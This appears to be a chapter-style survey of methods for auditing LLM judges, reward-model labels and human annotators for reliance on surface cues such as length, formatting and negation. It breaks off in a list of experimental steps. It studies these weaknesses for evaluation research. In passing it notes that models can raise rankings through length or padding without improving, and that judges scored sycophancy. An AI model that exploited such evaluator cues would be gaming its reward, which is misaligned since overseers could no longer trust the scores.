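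An expert listing facial cues would probably include age, sex, race and skin colour, and perhaps some traits from earlier psychology, such as how dominant, trustworthy, competent and attractive a face looks. Together these eight cues explained only 22.3% of the variation in the network's predictions, and controlling for them hardly reduced its ability to predict the judges' decisions. Ludwig and Mullainathan also paid people to guess whom the judges had jailed. The guesses were modestly better than chance, but they didn't account for the network's success either.

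### Asking the evaluator for sub-judgements

With text, a cheap first step is to ask the evaluator to rate separate criteria and then check whether the ratings add up to its verdict. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, did this on Arena-Hard Auto, a test of chat models built from 500 difficult questions that people had asked on Chatbot Arena. An LLM judge compared each response with a baseline model's on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. All six ratings used a five-step scale. The regression was

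$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5}\beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

where $o_i$ is the overall verdict on comparison $i$ and $f_{ij}$ is the rating on criterion $j$. A second version added squares and products of the ratings, which improved the fit only slightly. The table gives the share of variance in the overall verdicts that even the second version left unexplained.

| Judge | Unexplained |
|---|---|
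| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

A hidden cue would account for only part of the 90%. The judges were instructed to consider how much each criterion should count for the particular task. If a judge followed that instruction and gave correctness more weight on a factual question than on a poem, a regression with one set of weights would make its verdicts look incoherent. Fitting separate weights for each type of question would show how much of the 90% comes from judges changing their weights in this way. Some of the rest is ordinary inconsistency.

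The software also failed to extract 13–17% of DeepSeek's ratings when the model ran without reasoning, and it recorded them as "no preference". These errors have a limited effect, because if the overall verdicts had followed the criteria exactly, replacing a random 15% of the criterion ratings with the average rating would still have left about 85% of the variance explained. The five official criteria are therefore a poor surrogate for this judge.

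A close fit wouldn't have been reassuring either. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria, so the five ratings carried little more information than one. A halo effect may explain some of the correlation, but part of it is probably genuine, because the models compared ranged in quality from OPT-125m, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4.

The regression's result also depends heavily on whether the auditor fits it to individual verdicts or to combined scores. When Feuer and colleagues used each model's final score on the test instead of the individual verdicts, the five criteria explained 99.8% of the variance. Each final score combines hundreds of verdicts, so the influences on individual verdicts largely cancelled out. An auditor should explain the individual verdicts, because a reward model learns from those.

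### What a judge perceives and how it weighs it

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reduced the risk of halo by asking about each attribute in a separate call. They gave 21 LLM judges 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public sources. For each of 87 attributes, from verbosity to factual accuracy, the judge said which response had more of it. Asking every question in both orders took 182.7 million calls, plus a separate call for each overall verdict.

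This design separates what a judge perceives from how the judge weighs it. Two teachers might agree that one essay has the clearer thesis and the other has more evidence, but disagree about which deserves the higher mark. In one example from the study, 19 judges compared two home-workout plans. All 19 found plan B more specific, and all 18 that answered consistently found plan A more insightful. Overall, however, eight chose A and eleven chose B.

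Across the whole collection, two judges agreed on 91.9% of the attribute comparisons when they chose the same winner, and still agreed on 85.9% when they chose different winners. These figures exclude two small models that chose the second response about 80% of the time.

They also count a comparison only if both judges gave the same answer in both orders. When the judges had picked different winners, only 22% of comparisons met this condition. If the first answer always counts, agreement between these judges falls from 85.9% to 69.5%. Under the same rule, judges across all pairs agree about attributes no more often than about winners (76.5% and 76.7%). If "no clear difference" counts as an answer, they agree less about attributes than about winners, with a kappa of 0.43 against 0.49. So judges do perceive clear differences the same way, but they often disagree about whether there is a clear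 difference.

The average also hides how much agreement varies by attribute. When the judges chose different winners, they agreed 96% of the time about which response was more verbose, but only 66% about which had the correct final answer and 64% about which was more factually accurate. Over all pairs, they agreed 91% of the time about the correct final answer and 85% about factual accuracy. Judges who disagree about the winner therefore often disagree about which response is correct, and different priorities explain only some of their conflicts.

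To measure each judge's priorities, Cao and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted the judge's overall verdicts, using its own 87 attribute comparisons as cues. Each judge's weights were stable, with a reliability of 0.91 to 0.99 when fitted on separate halves of the data and corrected for the smaller samples. Different judges' weights correlated at only 0.61 on average. The correlation was 0.94 in a simulation where every judge had the same true weights, so estimation error can't explain the difference. Differences in perception can't explain it either, because the correlation was 0.58 when every judge's regression used the majority's attribute comparisons instead of its own. Google's Gemma-4-31B weighted instruction-following above correctness, and the older Gemma-3-27B weighted empathy above correctness.

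Failures at the two stages need different remedies. Refitting the weights may help when a judge recognises the correct answer but chooses the other one, and it did bring all 21 judges closer to reference labels. It cannot supply the knowledge a judge lacks when it can't tell which answer is correct.

A list of 87 attributes is long but still fixed, so it can leave out a cue that the judges used. The regressions predicted 82% of the judges' overall verdicts. The judges gave each overall verdict only once, so the data cannot show whether the regressions missed the other 18% because of noise, combinations of attributes or an attribute that nobody included.

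### Learning features from the text

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) starts from the responses instead of a list of cues. Its method, WIMHF, first uses a language model to convert each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Subtracting response B's embedding from response A's gives a numerical record of how they differ, but none of the numbers means anything by itself.

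A sparse autoencoder turns this record into a few readable features. It is a small neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. In outline, with $e_\Delta$ for the difference between the embeddings,

$$z = \text{keep-largest}(W e_\Delta), \qquad \hat{e}_\Delta = D z$$

The matrix $W$ turns the 1,536 numbers into 32, and the next operation sets all but the largest few to zero, leaving an average of four per pair. The matrix $D$ then rebuilds the original difference from the remaining numbers. Training adjusts $W$ and $D$ to make $\hat{e}_\Delta$ as close to $e_\Delta$ as possible. Because the network can use so few numbers for each pair, its reconstruction is most accurate when each of the 32 stands for a difference that recurs across many pairs, such as a list in one response and plain paragraphs in the other. A positive value means A has more of the feature, and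 a negative value means B does.

The autoencoder never receives the labels, so the list of features is complete before anyone looks at a verdict, as it should be when an auditor writes the list by hand. The list also shows what a set of pairs can measure. In two of the label sets, PRISM and Community Alignment, annotators had the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model answered, while Community Alignment's came from one model prompted for diverse values and differed in content. If no response in a set refuses, no analysis of the labels can reveal how annotators feel about refusals.

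To name each feature, Movva and colleagues had GPT-5 look at five pairs with high values and describe what distinguished the responses. They repeated this five times with different examples. A smaller model then used each description to label 300 other pairs by which response fitted it better, if either did. A description's fidelity is the correlation between these labels and the feature's values. Movva and colleagues kept the description with the highest fidelity for each feature, and dropped the feature if that correlation was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

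This test is easy to pass. With 32 features and 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough, and a description with that correlation accounts for only about 3% of the variation in its feature. The reported fidelity is high for most features, but an auditor should publish the correlation for each description, not just that it passed.

The last step is the familiar logistic regression, fitted for one feature at a time with the difference in word count as a control.

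Fitting features separately can attribute the same effect to two overlapping features. This doesn't seem to have been a serious problem here, because when the researchers put the ten strongest features for each of five label sets into joint regressions, 47 of the 50 remained significant.

Across seven label sets, a regression on all 32 readable features reached an average area under the ROC curve of 0.672 (chance is 0.5). A reward model trained on the same labels reached 0.766, so the features captured about two thirds of the predictable signal. They also kept 84% of the above-chance performance of a regression on the full embeddings, which puts that regression at roughly 0.70. By that estimate, only about a third of the gap between the features and the reward model comes from reducing the embeddings to 32 features. The rest comes from information that the reward model uses but a weighted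 sum of embedding differences misses.

Some of the effects were large. The table shows how much a response's predicted chance of winning changed when it had more of a feature, with length held constant.

| Label set | Feature of the response | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| hh-rlhf | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
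| hh-rlhf | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

On Arena, the refusal feature had high values for pairs where one response correctly refused a toxic request and the other often supplied unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe response. Annotators for hh-rlhf tended to prefer the safer response to violent and illegal requests, so a developer who mixes the two datasets trains on contradictory labels. A surrogate limited to length and formatting would have missed these preferences. A developer can also use the refusal feature to find the pairs responsible and relabel them.

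The sustainability result shows why a weight needs interpretation. Three quarters of the Community Alignment annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to the subject probably doesn't explain it. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that the prompts had little to do with sustainability. The annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant advice. The regression could not distinguish the two explanations because it had a feature for the topic but none for relevance.

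WIMHF can also miss cues. It embeds only the responses, so a feature cannot directly express that an answer is too long for its question, although adding the prompt did not consistently improve prediction. The autoencoder tends to capture differences that change the embedding a lot, and one wrong digit in a calculation may hardly change it. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so their results don't show how well the method detects annotators who reward or overlook such errors.

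### Letting a language model propose the features

A language model can also read the pairs and suggest in words what distinguishes the winners. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) presents an early version of this approach. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model uses it to judge responses. The inverse problem is to recover a constitution from existing judgements.

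Their procedure shows an LLM one pair at a time, with the winner marked, and asks for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It groups near-duplicate principles and keeps one from each group. An LLM then applies every remaining principle to every pair. The procedure discards principles that are wrong more often than right or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect votes and keeps the top few as the constitution.

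Researchers can test a constitution by checking whether an LLM that follows it reproduces labels the LLM has not seen. This test is weak on ordinary human preferences because the LLM already shares most of them. With 65 training pairs from AlpacaEval, a constitution did not noticeably improve GPT-4o's agreement with the annotators, so Findeis and colleagues also reversed every label. GPT-4o's agreement with the reversed labels was 27% without a constitution and 66% with one, which shows that the constitution carried information about the labels. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions, so a failed reconstruction may reflect a weak LLM rather than a bad constitution. Even when reconstruction succeeds, the constitution may not be the only one that works, since different principles can reproduce the same choices.

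An LLM that knows which response won can nearly always give a plausible reason. Movva and colleagues compared WIMHF with Inverse Constitutional AI on five label sets, taking ten features from each method per set. Of WIMHF's 50 features, 43 significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. The Inverse Constitutional AI features tended to be general, such as answering the question directly with specifics, and on Arena they missed the preferences for formatting and for unsafe answers. But 21 of them still added predictive information when the regression included both methods' features, so the methods partly complement each other.

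Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, do not tell the LLM which item won. It compares two items, names the features on which they differ and says which item has more of each. A second call merges different wordings into a shared list. A statistical model then estimates every item's score on every feature from which features the LLM mentioned and which it left out. If $\Delta_k$ is the first item's score on feature $k$ minus the second's, and $\sigma(x)$ stands for $1/(1+e^{-x})$, then

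$$P(k \text{ mentioned}) = \sigma\big(\log(2\cosh\Delta_k) + \gamma_k\big), \qquad P(\text{first has more} \mid k \text{ mentioned}) = \sigma(\Delta_k + \beta)$$

The first expression rises as the gap between the two items' scores grows, whichever item scores higher. With $\gamma_k=-2$, the LLM mentions the feature in 21% of pairs with equal scores and in 50% of pairs two units apart. The term $\gamma_k$ accounts for the LLM's tendency to mention some features more readily than others, and $\beta$ accounts for its bias toward the first or second item. The method then drops features whose scores are mostly estimation error.

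In a test on 200 artificial cover letters with 16 relevant features planted in them, the method recovered all 16 and cost $3.45. GPT-5.4, given all the letters at once and asked for the features, recovered 13 and cost $0.26, which may be good enough for a first look.

Results on real data were more modest. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their mind. The method found 16 reliable features of replies, such as concrete illustrations and structured rebuttals. A regression on them picked the persuasive reply in 62.1% of 800 held-out pairs, compared with 59.3% for word count alone. Each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so the features may have added little to what length already predicted. Still, these human-readable features did about as well as an embedding with 3,072 numbers.

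Arnaudo and colleagues also adapted the method to audit LLM judges. A judge first chooses the better of two essays and then lists the qualities in which the winner is ahead. The model assumes that the feature scores add up to the verdict:

$$P(\text{first essay wins}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k \Delta_k + \beta\Big)$$

The wider the spread of a judge's scores on a feature, the more that feature influences its verdicts. When four judges from different companies compared persuasive school essays, control of the thesis had about the same influence on each judge's verdicts, with spreads between 0.94 and 1.01, but the spread for control of individual sentences ranged from 0.82 to 2.11. On the study's two essay collections, the position term reached a magnitude of 2.6 for one judge. At that value, a judge comparing two equally good essays would choose the one in its favoured position 93% of the time.

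This version is less useful for finding surface cues, because it relies on the reasons a judge gives. The judges were also instructed not to count length in itself as a difference. A judge that rewarded long essays anyway would have to cite something else, perhaps the development of the argument, and the effect of length would appear in the model as an effect of that reason. Such an audit would also miss the essay teacher who unknowingly marks by page count. It therefore makes sense to include length and other measurable surface cues as controls, whatever reasons the judge gives.

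### Wrong names and accidental companions

A discovered feature is only as useful as its description, and Movva and colleagues acknowledge that a short phrase rarely captures everything a feature responds to. They recommend reading pairs with low, middling and high values of the feature, since the top examples alone can be misleading. They also compared the features with the reasons annotators had written for 5,000 choices. At least one of the four active features matched the reason in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. The descriptions clearly relate to what annotators had in mind, but many matches would occur even with the wrong features.

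Ludwig and Mullainathan took more care in naming the cue. They worried that researchers looking for a pattern would see whatever they expected. Real photographs also differ in too many ways at once. So they used a generative model to alter a face until the network's predicted chance of detention rose or fell, while changing as little else as possible. Online participants saw pairs of altered faces, guessed which one had the higher predicted risk and learned whether they were right. Their accuracy rose from just above 50% to nearly 70%, and many of them independently said that one face looked better groomed.

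A separate group then rated real mug shots for grooming, and the ratings correlated with the network's predictions. The researchers repeated the process with grooming held constant, and participants named a second feature, a fuller or heavier face. Judges more often released defendants who were well-groomed or had heavier faces. Detention rates differed by 5.5 points between the top and bottom quarters for grooming, and by 7 points for heaviness. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known of either pattern.

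An auditor of text can use the same middle step. To do this, the auditor asks someone who wasn't involved in the discovery to label new pairs using only the feature's description, then replaces the feature with these labels in the regression. If the effect shrinks, the description misses part of what the feature measured. The new pairs should come from prompts that weren't used in the search.

Even a well-named feature may only correlate with the cue that the evaluator uses. Movva and colleagues don't claim that their features cause annotators' choices, and they point out that a model can learn a feature from the labels either way. A developer can therefore use these correlations to identify what a reward model might learn, but not to establish what the annotators relied on.

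Ludwig and Mullainathan's checks suggested that grooming was not simply a proxy for poverty, drug use or mental illness. They then asked participants to act as judges, showing them a criminal record and a mug shot randomly altered to make the defendant look more or less groomed, or more or less heavy. Participants more often chose to jail defendants who looked less groomed or had thinner faces. Because the alterations were random, the experiment shows that these features can influence such decisions, but the participants were not judges, and the researchers do not claim to have shown what influenced the real ones.

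## Deciding whether reliance on a cue is a fault

A surrogate can show that an evaluator favors longer answers, but not whether it should. A longer answer may be padded, or it may cover more of the question. An auditor has to check the evaluator's verdicts against an outside standard. For some tasks the right answer eventually becomes known, but for most the only standard is a set of labels from other people, who may have the same fault. Sometimes people also disagree about whether length should count at all.

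### When the right answer becomes known

Developers can use the lens model's method of fitting one regression to the verdicts and another to the outcomes, using the same cues, and comparing the weights. Suppose exactly one answer in each pair of maths answers is right, and a regression predicting which one gives length a weight of 0.2 and showing the working a weight of 0.6. An evaluator that always picked the right answer would have exactly these weights, so a positive weight on length is not in itself a fault. If the evaluator instead picked the wrong answer in a random quarter of pairs, both weights would shrink by about half, to 0.1 and 0.3. An evaluator with weights of 0.8 on length and 0.6 on showing the working relies too much on length, because random errors would have shrunk both weights.

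In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) used this comparison to audit risk scores, some of which had secret formulas. They fitted a mimic model to the scores and an outcome model to what later happened to the same people. Both were additive models with a curve for each cue, so subtracting a cue's outcome curve from its mimic curve shows where the score adds more risk than the outcomes justify. The two models have to be of the same kind and have parts that correspond, which two decision trees, for example, may not. The scores also have to be on the same scale as the outcomes, so the researchers rescaled two of the four scores before fitting.

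The first tests of the method used scores whose ingredients were known. One score estimated whether a person stopped by the New York police had a weapon, giving three points for one circumstance and one point each for two others. The mimic model recovered those weights from 126,457 stops and gave the remaining cues a weight of zero. The other was a Chicago police score for the risk of involvement in a shooting. The police said that it used eight of the 16 cues in the data, and the mimic model gave the other eight almost no weight. The outcome model did give weight to those eight, which included race and sex, so they contained useful information that the police had chosen not to use. Outcomes can therefore show that a cue is predictive, but not that an evaluator should use it.

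The main audit concerned COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The mimic and outcome models agreed closely on the effect of previous offences, which makes their disagreements elsewhere more credible. Relative to the outcomes, COMPAS overestimated the risk for Black defendants and women and underestimated it for white defendants. It also treated 18- and 19-year-olds as low-risk, although they were the most likely to reoffend. Tan and colleagues warn that past discrimination may have biased the outcomes. If the records overstate reoffending by Black defendants, COMPAS overestimates their risk by more than this comparison shows.

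The curves can also differ for reasons other than a fault in the score. Only 3% of the people in the data were between 18 and 20, and only 19% were women, so the estimates for those groups are less certain. COMPAS may also use information that the auditors lacked. Tan and colleagues tested for this by checking whether the mimic model and the outcome model made their largest errors on the same people. The correlation between the two models' errors resembles $C$ in the lens model equation, and it rises when both models lack a cue that influences the score and predicts the outcome. It was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores. Even a flexible model was typically off by about 2 points on COMPAS's ten-point scale, so the audit data probably lack important information.

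An evaluator's decisions sometimes determine which outcomes anyone can observe. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) faced this problem in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, a study of how emergency doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack. Their data cover 246,265 visits to one large hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors ordered tests in 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of the tested patients went on to have a blocked artery treated. The researchers trained a model to predict that outcome from 16,405 facts available when the patient arrived, then applied it to patients outside its training data.

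It was fairly easy to show that doctors tested too many low-risk patients, because tested patients have results. In the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, about 1% of tests led to treatment, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. The researchers estimated that 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life gained. The average over all tests was $89,714, an acceptable figure that hid how many tests were poor value.

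It was harder to show that doctors had missed high-risk patients. Doctors left more than 60% of the patients in the highest-risk group untested, but they had information the model lacked, such as how ill a patient looked. When the researchers added electrocardiogram data, the predicted risk fell for every highest-risk untested patient who had a recording. A doctor's disagreement with the model was therefore not enough to show an error.

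Mullainathan and Obermeyer instead looked at what happened to the untested patients. Among those with the highest predicted risk, 15.6% died or had a serious heart problem within 30 days. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk is 2%. The doctors might have recognised the danger but judged these patients too frail for treatment. To check this, the researchers looked at untested patients who had not even had an ECG, a cheap test that doctors give to anyone they suspect of heart trouble. In the highest-risk quarter of this group, 4.3% still had one of these outcomes. Some shifts also tested more patients than others for reasons unrelated to who came in. High-risk patients who arrived on the shifts that tested most were about a third less likely to die within a year than those on the shifts that tested least.

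After establishing that the doctors made errors, the researchers could ask which cues they had misused. At the same predicted risk, patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to get a test. Chest pain is a real sign of a heart attack, so doctors were right to consider it, but they gave it too much weight and gave too little to past laboratory results and vital signs. Their decisions also matched a risk model with 49 variables more closely than one with 224, although the larger model predicted the test results better.

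Developers create the same gap in their data when they fact-check only the answers that their graders approve. They learn how many approved answers are wrong, but not how many good answers the graders rejected. Unlike the hospital, they can fix this with little effort by checking a random sample of the rejected answers.

### When the only standard is other people's labels

Most AI outputs never turn out right or wrong in this way, so developers compare an evaluator with labels from people they trust more. High agreement is reassuring only if an evaluator has to assess the construct to achieve it. Chen and colleagues, who also tested LLM judges on overstated scientific claims, propose a measure of this called validation power:

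$$\text{validation power} = a_{\text{human}} - a_{\text{blind}}$$

Validation power is $a_{\text{human}} - a_{\text{blind}}$, where $a_{\text{human}}$ is the human ceiling of agreement with the label set and $a_{\text{blind}}$ is the agreement of the best construct-blind predictor. Suppose the human ceiling is 85% and an LLM judge agrees with 80% of the labels. If the best construct-blind predictor only counts words and also reaches 80%, validation power is 5 points, and the judge may only be counting words too. If the word counter reaches 55%, validation power is 30 points, and the judge's 80% is evidence that it does more than count words.

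Chen and colleagues used three simple predictors. The first has only the length of each response. The second has ten counts and rates, including punctuation, digits and hedging words such as "might". The third has short strings of characters, which can pick up some vocabulary as well as style. None of them has the evidence needed to check a claim. In August 2026 the researchers reported how well the best predictor did on five public label sets:

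| Label set | What decided the label | Pairs | Labels recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 2,575 | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | How the pair was built | 2,985 | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | How the pair was built | 5,926 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | How the pair was built | 3,981 | 54.7% |
| HelpSteer2 | Human ratings of single responses | none | not applicable |

The simple predictors recovered 55% to 67% of the labels in four of the five public sets, where guessing would recover 50%. The fifth, HelpSteer2, is excluded because it has no pairs. The same predictors recovered 99.6% of the labels in a set of scientific claims where the label depended entirely on how the text had been generated. Labels in the public sets are much less predictable than that, but a judge that matched 70% of MT-Bench's votes would still have given little evidence of good judgment, since simple predictors reach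 as much as 67% on these sets.

RewardBench shows how a control for length can fail. Chen and colleagues describe its design as keeping the preferred response no longer than the rejected one, so that a model could not score well by choosing long answers. Not all pairs in the released data follow this design, since the preferred response is longer in 40.3% of them. Choosing the shorter response is right for the other 59.7%, so a reward model that has only learned to prefer short answers will score above chance. RM-Bench does better because it includes every response at three levels of style and compares all the combinations, which leaves style with little connection to the right answer.

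Chen and colleagues stress that a label set can look sound when a predictor is given one response at a time and unsound when it is given both. Their figures are weaker evidence for this than the paper suggests. For MT-Bench, they contrast 0.30 for single responses with 67.4% for pairs, but only the first figure is corrected for chance. The same correction makes the paired figure 0.35. For RewardBench, the paired figure is lower than the single one (0.25 against 0.30). It is still sensible to give the predictor whatever the judge will have, because a rule such as "choose the longer one" requires seeing both responses.

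Correct labels can have low validation power too. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) audited TruthfulQA, a widely used test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The test has 790 questions, each with one true and one false answer. A logistic regression classified 68.9% of the answers correctly from six features of the answer alone: the number of negative words, whether the answer begins with one, the rate of hedging, the word count, the average word length and the variety of words. Removing the count of negative words lowered accuracy the most, to 62.5%, while removing any other single feature lowered it by less than one percentage point.

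The answers were labelled correctly. Many TruthfulQA questions are about popular misconceptions, so the true answer is often "no". Relying on negation therefore works within TruthfulQA, and a high score there doesn't distinguish a judge that knows the facts from one that has learned to favour denials. Relying on negation would fail on questions whose true answers are mostly "yes".

Namjoo and colleagues found a far worse case in HaluEval QA, a set of true and invented answers. The invented answers average 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3. The six features separated the two with an area under the ROC curve of 0.973, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. HaluBench, another test of the same ability, took 10,000 of its 14,900 examples from HaluEval QA, so it has the same problem. Other sets scored close to chance, including PIQA at 0.509 and BoolQ at 0.525. A low score doesn't rule out surface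 cues, because a better predictor might find some that these six features miss.

The idea is older than LLM judges. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Namjoo and colleagues recount that in 2018 Gururangan and colleagues trained models on the second sentence alone. The models were right about 67% of the time on SNLI, a standard dataset, although the question makes no sense without the first sentence. Poliak and colleagues extended the finding to ten inference datasets. Researchers call such tests hypothesis-only baselines, or partial-input baselines when they withhold some other part of the input.

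A year later, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, asked whether models were learning the habits of the people who made the data. They studied three datasets in which a few workers had written most of the examples. Adding the writer's identity to each example raised a model's accuracy by 1.6 to 4.2 points, though the gain on CommonsenseQA could have been chance. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy was up to 23 points lower when the test questions came from workers whose writing was not in the training data. For the most prolific workers on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, adding a few of a worker's examples to the training data raised accuracy on the rest by 10 to 20 points, so their questions were not simply harder.

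These workers wrote the examples as well as labelling them, so their habits could affect the data in more ways than those of annotators who only vote on finished responses. Still, the same check is worth running on preference labels. An auditor can fit the surrogate or reward model to one group of annotators' verdicts and test it on the verdicts of others. If the model is much less accurate on those than on new prompts judged by the first group, it has learned something specific to that group.

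### Why agreement between people is not the ceiling

Validation power requires a human ceiling, which can be higher than the rate at which two people agree. The repeat-agreement formula works for two people as well as for one person's repeats. If two people agree on 64.6% of pairs, a predictor that always gave their shared usual answer could match about 77% of single votes, because $0.77^2+0.23^2$ is about 0.646.

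That is the most favourable case, and the real ceiling lies between 64.6% and 77%. Collecting more votes per pair raises the ceiling. In the most favourable case, the usual answer would match the majority of three voters about 87% of the time.

A small test supported the arithmetic. For *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, two of the researchers each labelled the same 204 comparisons, and an LLM judge gave a probability for its preferred answer in each. If each researcher had chosen that answer with the judge's probability, they would have agreed on 52% of the comparisons that were hardest for the judge and 82% of the easiest. They actually agreed on 55% of the hardest and 82% of the easiest.

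If we treat agreement between humans as the maximum possible score, an automated judge can score above it. In *ReFigBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, the automated judge matched individual human preferences 72.4% of the time, more often than two annotators agreed with each other.

Published agreement figures for MT-Bench are easy to misuse because they cover different subsets of the votes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the benchmark, reported that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. *SeaExam and SeaBench* (2025) gives that paper's figure for human agreement as 81.5% without ties and 65% with ties. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports 82.7%. *BayesJudge* (2026) uses only the 303 comparisons with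 exactly two human votes, and in its test portion one person's vote predicted the other's 65.6% of the time. *OSCAR* (2026) uses 1,689 votes on first replies.

The lowest figure, 53.0%, comes from *STABLEVAL* (2026) and probably measures something other than agreement between annotators. *STABLEVAL* counts 6,710 annotations of 960 responses, while Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes on pairs, so it seems to count each vote twice, once for each response. Grouping votes by response would record a disagreement between annotators when a response beats a weak rival and loses to a strong one, even if everyone agreed about both pairs.

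Chen and colleagues predicted 67.4% of MT-Bench votes from surface cues. Their predictors chose between two options, so the closer comparison is human agreement without ties, which is 81.5%. Compared with the 65% agreement that includes ties, surface cues would seem to predict votes better than people do. Agreement of 81.5% implies a ceiling between 81.5% and about 90%, which would put MT-Bench's validation power between 14 and 22 points. This estimate is rough because the 67.4% and 81.5% may not cover the same pairs. A better estimate would take the ceiling and the construct-blind predictor's accuracy from the same votes.

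### When people dispute the standard

Surface cues predict MT-Bench's votes well, but Chen and colleagues could not say whether this is because the labels are flawed or because people really do prefer longer answers. More data of the same kind would not have told them. The effect of length can be large. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of LLM judges on medical questions, doubling an answer's length was associated with ranking 1.31 places higher, after adjusting for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position. Whether this is a fault in the judges depends on what the extra words contained and what the ranking was for.

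The argument for calling the preference for length a bias is that people use these labels as evidence of something else. Someone who asks a medical question needs a safe answer, but *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred responses to clinical cases were systematically longer, while preference was negatively associated with the safety-critical parts of a scoring rubric. Length is also easy to produce, so a developer can raise a model's ranking without improving the model. And voters may not have considered whether length should count. *compar:IA* (2026), a report on the French government's comparison site, notes that some users may not read both responses carefully and may go by length, tone or formatting. On this view, a preference for length is often a shortcut that voters would reject if someone pointed it out.

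One defence of relying on length is that developers collect preference labels because nobody can write down what makes an answer helpful. An auditor who removes whatever looks superficial therefore replaces the users' standard with their own. Longer answers often do contain more, and headings and lists help people find what they need. Correcting for length can also do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments with two methods that made reward models less sensitive to length. Both lowered the models' overall accuracy at predicting preferences and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

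Neither side can persuade the other with its evidence, because each assumes its own standard for what counts as an error. The clinical study treats safety as the construct being measured, so it counts long, unsafe answers as errors. The experiments with reward models assume that the annotators were right, so a short answer counts as an error when annotators preferred the long one.

Experiments that change length directly don't fully settle whether relying on it is a fault, either. In the pairs people first judged for *JudgmentBench* (2026), the output designed to be better was longer 99.3% of the time, and people chose it 66.9% of the time. Returning annotators then judged the pairs again, in new versions that reversed which output was longer. If reversing the lengths changes nothing else, half the fall in the better output's win rate is the effect of length. For example, if the rate fell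 from 67% to 55%, length would account for 6 of the original 17 points above 50%, and everything else for 11. But the researchers caution that those 6 points would not all be bias, because longer outputs may contain more useful analysis and rewriting may change quality in other ways.

Comparing how a cue correlates with scores across different kinds of item can rule out the explanation that a grader reacts only to that cue. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports on LLM judges that scored Google's Gemini models for sycophancy. Longer responses got higher sycophancy scores in most categories, with a correlation of 0.548 where the user claimed authority. The judges may have reacted to length, or sycophantic responses may tend to be longer. But where users sought praise for themselves, the correlation was −0.163, because the most flattering responses there were short and gushing. Judges that reacted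 only to length would have shown a positive correlation in every category. These judges could still have some bias towards length as well as a real ability to recognise flattery.

Some reliance on length is a fault by either standard. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and added a reworded copy of each list, which made the answers longer without adding information. Two early judges, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5, preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. *AudioJudge* (2025) took pairs of spoken answers that people had rated as ties and had models judge them. All of the models favoured the longer answer, so they were not reproducing those people's preferences.

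Whether reliance on a cue is a fault can depend on what the labels are meant to record, which whoever commissions them should state before seeing the surrogate's weights. If a label records which answer is correct or safe, any weight on length beyond what correctness or safety explains is a fault. If it records which answer a user would rather receive, a preference for length can be part of what it should capture. Even then, an auditor can ask a sample of voters to read both responses in full and vote again. Any part of the length effect that disappears came from not reading, and few people would defend it as a preference. Much of the dispute arises because one vote has to record both correctness and preference. Asking annotators to judge each separately lets a developer use each label for its own purpose.

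## Confirming the reliance by controlled edits

A surrogate's weight on length shows only a correlation, so the evaluator may be responding to something that usually comes with length. To test this, the auditor makes a response longer, keeps everything else the same and checks whether the verdict changes.

### Running the experiment

For an evaluator that chooses between two responses, the experiment has five steps.

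1. Draw pairs at random from the pool that the labels will cover.
2. Pick one response in each pair at random and write a longer version that adds nothing.
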